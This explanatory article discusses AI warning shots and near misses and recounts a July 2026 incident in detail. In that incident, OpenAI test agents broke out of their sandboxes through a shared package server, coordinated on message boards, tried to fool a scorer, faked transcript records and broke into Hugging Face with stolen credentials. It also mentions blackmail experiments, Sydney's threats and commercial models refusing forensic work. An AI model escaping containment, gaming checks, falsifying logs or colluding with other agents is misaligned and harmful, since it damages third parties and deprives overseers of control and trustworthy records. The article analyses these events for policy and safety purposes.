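# Warning Shots and Near Misses as Evidence for AI Policy

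## What near misses and warning shots are

In writing on AI policy, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives people reason to take a larger danger more seriously. Usually an AI system has done something alarming but caused little damage. For example, a chatbot threatens its users, or an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) gets out of its test environment. Safety engineers have an older, related term, "near miss", for an event that could have led to a particular harm but did not.

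Both terms matter because governments and companies often act on a danger only after it has visibly hurt someone. With most technologies, society survives the first bad accident and can write rules to prevent the next one. Some AI researchers fear harms that would not leave that chance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND, describes one class of these harms as "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence before accepting strict rules is relying on smaller events to come first and on people to interpret them correctly.

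A large harm does not guarantee a response either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that favours a halt to frontier AI development, gives the example of COVID-19. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, but societies have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air.

### The terms

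Suppose an airliner lands while another aircraft is still crossing the runway, and they miss each other by ten metres. The landing is a near miss for a collision. If the hard braking breaks a passenger's wrist, the landing is also an accident, meaning an unintended event that causes harm of any size. We can therefore say whether an event was a near miss only after specifying the harm in question.

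A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to a serious accident. For example, a controller who clears two aircraft onto the same runway completes a step on the path to a collision, even if one of the pilots notices in good time and stops. Analysts can call an event a precursor only if they have already worked out the path.

These words all describe what happened, whereas "warning shot" describes what somebody can learn from it. The runway scare is a warning shot if it gives the airport's managers reason to think a collision is more likely than they had assumed. An inspector who has been writing memos about that crossing for years may learn almost nothing new from it. Accidents can also be warning shots, as can experiments that put nobody at risk. People can have good reason to worry and still carry on as before. A heeded warning is a warning shot that leads to action that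 reduces the larger danger, so sacking the controller but leaving the crossing as it was would not qualify.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly distinguishes a warning shot that occurs from one that succeeds by leading to effective action. Several of its eight criteria concern onlookers at least as much as the AI, since the event must make an impression on them, surprise them, and look to them like the work of AI. The event must also produce backlash against AI development, which makes one particular remedy part of the test. Yet heeding a warning requires only reducing the danger. A government might do that by hardening its water utilities after an AI-aided attack, but this response would not meet the backlash criterion.

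"Incident" is a more confusing term because different bodies define it differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that covers both harm events and near misses. They distinguish these from a hazard, which is a condition in the system, and a situation, in which that condition meets an outside environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for what could plausibly lead to harm, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains. An agent that nearly deletes a hospital's records has caused an incident under Wei and Heim's definition and a hazard under the OECD's, so two careful counts of AI incidents can differ widely even when the people counting agree on the facts.

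### From fire alarms to warning shots

AI safety writers first argued about a different metaphor, the fire alarm. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He drew on a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups responded much less often, each afraid of looking foolish in front of the others. In the passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces, Yudkowsky grants that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but says it creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

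The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* compares warning shots with fire alarms. A typical warning shot would be an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory, while a typical fire alarm would be an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people had widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. People never agreed on such a marker. AI passed milestones in chess, Go and the Turing test without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

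Daniel Kokotajlo opened discussion of the newer term, "warning shot", in March 2020 by asking *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* He used it for an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, including governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). By "substantial" he meant more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea.

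One reply said Kokotajlo's definition set a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably fail as a warning about pandemics that threaten humanity's existence. With a more normal bar, the respondent expected plenty of cases, such as AI employees that embezzle funds, assistants that threaten and manipulate their users, and soldiers that desert. Donald Hobson pointed out that the definition didn't require a machine to misbehave, so a very well written book could qualify.

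Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, tied the term "warning shot" more closely to the behaviour of AI systems. In this literature, an AI seeks power when it gathers resources or evades control because doing so would help with almost any goal. Carlsmith was interested in failures of that kind in systems still weak enough for people to correct.

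The term "warning shot" has a narrow sense, an AI's failed attempt to gain power, and a broad one, anything that raises concern. Some writers on existential risk use it even more strictly, for a global catastrophe that humanity survives and learns from. Much of the disagreement about whether warning shots will come stems from people using different senses of the term. For example, a forecaster who expects no warning shots in the narrow sense could be right even if many chatbots embezzle money that year.

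### Gwern's objection

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that the idea of a warning shot is misleading because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. It therefore tends to look amateurish, even adorable, and anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a minor bug that an engineer has already patched. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot are therefore promising only to worry once some event convinces them.

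Gwern draws a parallel with the Cold War. Some people are frightened to learn of the times when commanders ordered or almost ordered nuclear attacks, while others conclude that the danger was overblown because no city was destroyed. When the second reaction becomes habitual in an organisation, safety researchers call it the normalisation of deviance. A fault recurs without consequence, staff have every incentive to ignore it, and after a disaster investigators find many recorded warnings.

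Part of this objection rests on a definition that others do not share. In Kokotajlo's example, an AI conquers North Korea, which is a significant event. But the charge of circularity holds without that premise, against any definition that identifies a warning shot by its effect. If a warning shot is whatever changes most sceptics' minds, nobody can recognise one until those minds have changed, so "wait for a warning shot" gives no guidance.

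Defining a warning shot as an event that gives reason to worry avoids the circularity. Whether an event gives reason to worry depends on how much more probable it was if the danger is real than if it is not (the likelihood ratio), and people can debate that even when everyone else dismisses the event. Calling something a warning shot is still an inference, as Gwern insists, but so is calling something a near miss. Nobody observes the collision that did not happen, so saying that it could have happened requires a judgement about aircraft, brakes and wet tarmac.

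Gwern's argument does defeat the open-ended promise to act after a warning shot. Anyone who wants to wait for one has to say beforehand what kind of event would count and which danger it would warn of. Otherwise, they can dismiss each new event afterward as the wrong kind.

### The federal definitions of October 2026

US agencies have instead defined events by the limits that an agent breaks. On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs executive agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The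 term therefore does not indicate how capable the agents are.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the intended task or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

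An action is "uninstructed", as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports, if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agent has acted on instructions, and the agencies do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into somebody else's server on its own initiative can cause both kinds of incident at once.

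Neither definition depends on harm. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. His example is an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer reasonably thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, even though it did almost no damage.

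In the federal vocabulary, a control near-miss is an event that almost broke a limit, whereas a near miss in the older safety vocabulary is one that almost caused an injury. A completed control incident, in which the limit was broken, may therefore be only a near miss in the older sense, or may have come nowhere near causing an injury.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga complains that the definition leaves out agents that attackers have hijacked. The complaint is fair for a company with a compromised server, since its clean-up is much the same either way. But the exclusion makes the category useful to anyone trying to learn whether AI systems depart from their instructions unprompted. A bigger weakness is that the terms "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to the judgement of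 whichever company writes the report.

### Four cases

Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar, and about half reached an outside party. In one case, 15 systems, including one at a security vendor, installed a malicious software package that came from an Anthropic test. This was a small accident for the owners of those systems, and also a near miss for a much wider infection if the package could have spread further. It is harder to say whether it was a near miss for loss of control in RAND's sense. To support that claim, someone would have to list the further steps between 15 infected systems and an AI that nobody can constrain, and explain what stopped them from happening. The same kind of explanation would be needed for the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing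 AI models.

Wei and Heim mention laboratory experiments by Lynch and colleagues in 2025 that showed AI models to be capable of blackmail and deception. The company and the blackmailed executive were fictional, so nobody came close to harm and "near miss" is the wrong term. In Wei and Heim's scheme, the experiments revealed a hazard. They can still be a warning shot, perhaps a better one than an accident, because researchers can repeat them and vary the conditions. Critics usually reply that the experimenters' prompts induced the behaviour, and sometimes they will be right.

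Laboratory tests can also affect systems outside the lab. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access open and some safeguards off. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. This was a near miss because one person's refusal kept the malicious code out of public software.

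In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It had no means of doing either, so this was not a near miss for murder. It was evidence about control over AI behaviour, because a leading company had unintentionally released a product that threatened its customers. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly announces that he will kill you. Adults laugh because children so reliably grow out of it, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI models. Sydney-like personas turned up in later models from other companies, possibly because those models were trained on web pages about Sydney. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, treated the threats as bugs to patch. If Gwern is right that the patches fixed nothing fundamental and that the public came to find the whole thing funny, Sydney was a modest warning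 shot that nobody heeded.

Wei and Heim also list a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. It can be a warning shot about larger misuse, such as AI-aided attacks on power grids, but it provides very little evidence about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes. It was not a near miss for fraud, because the harm occurred, or an accident, because the criminals intended it. It was also not a control incident, since the AI did what its users wanted.

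Some cases bear on both dangers. In 2025 Anthropic partially disrupted a cyber operation in which people directed its Claude Code agent at their targets and the agent did most of the work autonomously. The intent was human, but the operation also showed how much an agent could do with little supervision. Even so, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects that after a serious attack of this type, the public would direct its anger at the attacker, particularly a foreign one, and governments would respond by buying more AI for defence.

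NIST has begun to sort such cases for its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would group misuse by people with unintended actions by AI systems, which the October definitions separated.

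## The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It is the best documented AI incident of the year. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records.

### The task

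The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), under the instructions each agent had to use one particular flaw and would fail if it got in any other way.

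OpenAI wanted to find the limits of what its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

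The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other, because each one worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes shared a server called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages and had its own internet connection.

### Two months of earlier signs

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access. The agent tried to reach the internet by breaking through the package server, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own, using the server as a message board.

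By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders discovered on 5 July that the agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and rebuilt it with the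 known vulnerabilities fixed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At least two groups of OpenAI staff had therefore seen the message board before the breach. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

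### The break-in

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

The agents quickly found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into the targets. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

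On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal secret data. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several computing clusters. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them joined in.

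Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

The accounts differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR's account is better supported, since it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In its August post, OpenAI partly agreed with METR, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag.

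Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits much of the evidence, but METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gave the change an innocuous description. METR calls this straightforwardly malicious and deceptive.

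### The harm

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. The malicious code change never took effect because the proposal was closed without being merged.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, all apparently related to the ExploitGym benchmark or a similar one, CyberGym. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

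OpenAI found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data. The agents also took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched parts of the attack from it.

The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model, and they regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

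### Who noticed, and when

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face itself later detected the intrusion, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were. During its investigation, commercial AI models had refused to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

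On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had exposed any OpenAI data. It did not yet know that its own agents were involved. At 12:03 on 19 July an alert came about unusual account activity on the package server, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents read the stored secrets and took over the research cluster.

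OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

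OpenAI made its involvement public the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August chronology suggests that this gave the company too much credit. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI now estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that estimate.

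### What METR and Redwood found

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them inherited the notes of the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little of their computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. The group learned more about how to cheat from these experiments. But agents also duplicated work and ignored each other's requests to pause, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

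The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Some developed a tool that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands faked in this way. All the examples the researchers found were small tests. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, the aim was to trick the automatic scorer, and METR saw no case of agents trying to deceive a person.

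### The other incidents

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that occurred during misconfigured tests, including the Anthropic test that spread a malicious software package. In October, Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications and a false tip to police in Philadelphia. The first application dated from May, at least four months before the disclosure.

The table splits the OpenAI case into four events because the company took much longer to notice some than others. Numbers in brackets are days since the event began, and dashes mark missing dates.

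| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When those affected were told | Harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use exposed Hugging Face logins | 13 and 26 May | Late May, in part | – | Unauthorised use of accounts; a repository created | – |
| OpenAI agents take over the package server | 26 June | 27 June, in part (1); 5 July, in full (9) | Server's maker told of the flaw on 6 July (10) | Server outage | OpenAI took the server offline |
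| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July (8); link to Hugging Face on 20 July (9) | 20 July (9), after Hugging Face had found the breach itself | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories and many credentials taken | Many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| OpenAI agents take over a research cluster | 19 July | 19 July (0) | OpenAI was the victim | 956 secrets read | OpenAI stopped the tests |
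| Malicious package from an Anthropic test | – | – | – | Installed on 15 outside systems | – |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | July | – | – | None found | In one run, a software maintainer refused the malicious code |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | – | – | 20 incomplete applications | The State Department processed none |

The eight-day delay for the Hugging Face breach arguably understates how long OpenAI took to detect the problem. Agents had regained internet access on 8 July, eleven days before the alert, and the first note on the original message board dated from 12 May, 68 days before the alert. Even after some OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, the company did not open a security incident until 5 July, about 40 days later.

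### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during the training of the model chiefly responsible. But OpenAI had tuned the search to find the kinds of behaviour it already knew about from July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

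OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence about its own case. It chose the dates that the outside researchers could examine, which excluded the events in May and the takeover of the research cluster. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they admit that they weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

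Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers relied on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that agents had deleted messages, though METR thinks this is unlikely.

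The number of runs that passed without incident is also unclear. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week, but METR could not publish the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the main message board and at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute published a total for its July tests, and agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of those runs.

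These percentages come from hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. In follow-up experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. There is no comparable total of runs for the full set of cases that AI developers disclosed between July and October, so an overall rate cannot be calculated.

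## What near misses are evidence of

How much an incident should change our estimate of a larger danger depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident in a dangerous world divided by its probability in a safe one. An incident that was four times as probable in the dangerous world has a ratio of 4. If the ratio is 1, the incident should not change our estimate, however alarming it looked.

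### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance of a particular danger, such as AI agents trying to seize lasting control of the company that trains them. She can picture 1,000 possible worlds that all look like hers today. The danger is real in 50 of them and absent in the other 950.

An agent then breaks out of a test. Suppose a breakout like this would happen in 40% of the dangerous worlds and 10% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. That leaves 20 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 95 of the 950 safe ones consistent with what she has seen, so her probability of being in a dangerous world should rise from 5% to 20/115, or about 17%.

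Suppose instead that breakouts would happen in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 50% of the safe ones. The ratio is then 1.2. She is left with 30 dangerous worlds and 475 safe ones, so her probability rises only to about 6%, even though the breakout might be just as frightening to read about.

A shortcut is to multiply the odds by the ratio. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and a ratio of 4 turns this into 4 to 19. People can agree about an event and still remain far apart if they started with different probabilities. With a ratio of 4, someone who starts at 20% moves to 50%, while someone who starts at 0.1% moves to 0.4%.

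An analyst who would become more worried after a warning must become a little less worried when none comes. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, which is 50 dangerous worlds out of 1,000. Suppose also that the probability of seeing no warning by some date is 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. If no warning comes by that date, 20 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 855 of the 950 safe ones remain, so the analyst's probability falls to about 2.3%. A warning would have been six times as likely if the danger were real (0.6 versus 0.1), so it would have raised the probability to 24%.

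The absence of warnings is reassuring only if a warning could have occurred and someone would have noticed it. No AI agent broke out of a company's test network in 2015, but we can't infer anything about the danger from that, because no agent at the time could have done it. The absence of warnings would also be weaker evidence if AI systems could hide what they do.

### Rival readings of the Hugging Face breach

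Much of the argument about the July breach is over the likelihood ratio, although few of the participants put it that way. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute (a policy research group), objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". In comments reported by Common Dreams, she attributed the breach to faulty reward functions (the scoring rules used in training) and said that people had given the AI both the task and the access to do it. She added that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxing. If she is right, the breach was about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, because a program that earns points for hacking will hack whatever it can reach.

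Klonick (2026), a law professor, puts more of the blame on the company in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*. She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment, and then described the failure as a feat. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that takes an industry's most grandiose claims at face value and so helps to advertise its products. She also quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but worries that talk of machines too powerful to contain leads lawmakers to favor kill switches over the audits, incident reports and liability rules that she thinks the breach warrants.

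Paul Christiano gave nearly the opposite reading in lectures in November 2026. He co-invented a widely used method for training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke only for himself. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In that summary, the main differences were that the agents did not go as far as seeing humans as obstacles to overcome or wanting to take over fully.

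Christiano is alarmed by how fast AI abilities are growing, as well as by the breach, which is a warning about what agents do with those abilities. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him calling a surge of AI results in mathematics during October an "extremely alarming warning shot". He asked what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way.

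Between these positions, Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the breach a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but says the implications are real and extend well beyond one company. It compares AI models to genies, which grant wishes in ways nobody expected or wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI told it to, but argues that people who describe the breach as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

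Some of this dispute is about wording. Khlaaf's "faulty reward functions" are one of the main ways AI safety researchers expect misalignment to arise. Klonick is also largely defending a different hypothesis from Christiano's. The breach is very strong evidence that leading AI companies cannot reliably contain their own tests, and nobody on either side seems to doubt this. It is harder to judge whether the breach is evidence that AI agents will one day try to take control from people.

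### What the investigation found on the disputed points

The sandbox's weakness does not help decide between the readings, because an agent that cares only about its score would exploit it, and so would an agent that wants power. The useful evidence is how the agents reasoned and what they did once outside the sandbox. Khlaaf and Klonick both wrote before METR published its investigation on 26 August, so their accounts can be checked against evidence they had not seen.

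One agent reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, although this check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. So the agents knew about the limit and broke it, which counts against the mildest version of Khlaaf's reading, that they were simply carrying out their assignment. It does not count against her point about reward functions, because bad incentives can produce a system that knows the rules and breaks them anyway.

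The agents' motives fit her account better. METR had AI tools label the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one label per agent. The tools labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and only 21 in helping their peers or the group. METR's researchers had no time to inspect these labels carefully. But almost all of these reasons relate to passing the test, and the agents could have wanted even the credentials for that purpose.

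One of the main coordinators, for example, hoped that Hugging Face's systems connected to the programs the agents were supposed to hack. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to lose interest in a company it had just broken into.

Agents also agreed to experiments that would probably wreck their own runs, which an agent bent on survival should have refused. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent worried about losing a very large remaining budget, but concluded that the sacrifice was rational. This is evidence against a drive for self-preservation in individual agents. It is much less reassuring about groups, because people who plan to contain AI systems would like to assume that separate copies will not make sacrifices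 for each other. Training may explain these sacrifices. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR was not allowed to pursue this.

Christiano concedes that his reading has a gap on the treatment of people, and the findings mostly match that gap. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. But the agents said they were targeting the scorer, and they seemed to have little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a human investigator would certainly read.

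Some agents also held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either, but kept using other stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, worried that this might be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and asked the other agents for consent. METR counts this as a case in which ethical constraints stopped the agents, but says that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

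Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nonetheless came away more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had been wrong about, among them the scale of the attack, the agents' willingness to help each other and their efforts to manipulate logs. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, the breach feels to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She also says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. A reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for that.

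An expert's surprise deserves some weight because it shows that a common view of these systems was wrong. But the breach is evidence for a coming takeover only if it was more probable with a takeover coming than without one, and Cotra's surprise doesn't establish that likelihood ratio. On her earlier view, the breach may have been improbable either way.

The investigation did not cover the best tests of Christiano's reading. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation also excluded the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, arguably the part of the episode that looks most like an attempt to take control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future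 investigations to establish what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

The evidence that METR did have may also be skewed, because the AI model that read most of the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR fears that this made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, and correcting for that would help Christiano's case. METR also fears that it may have made their teamwork look too impressive, and a correction there would help Klonick's case.

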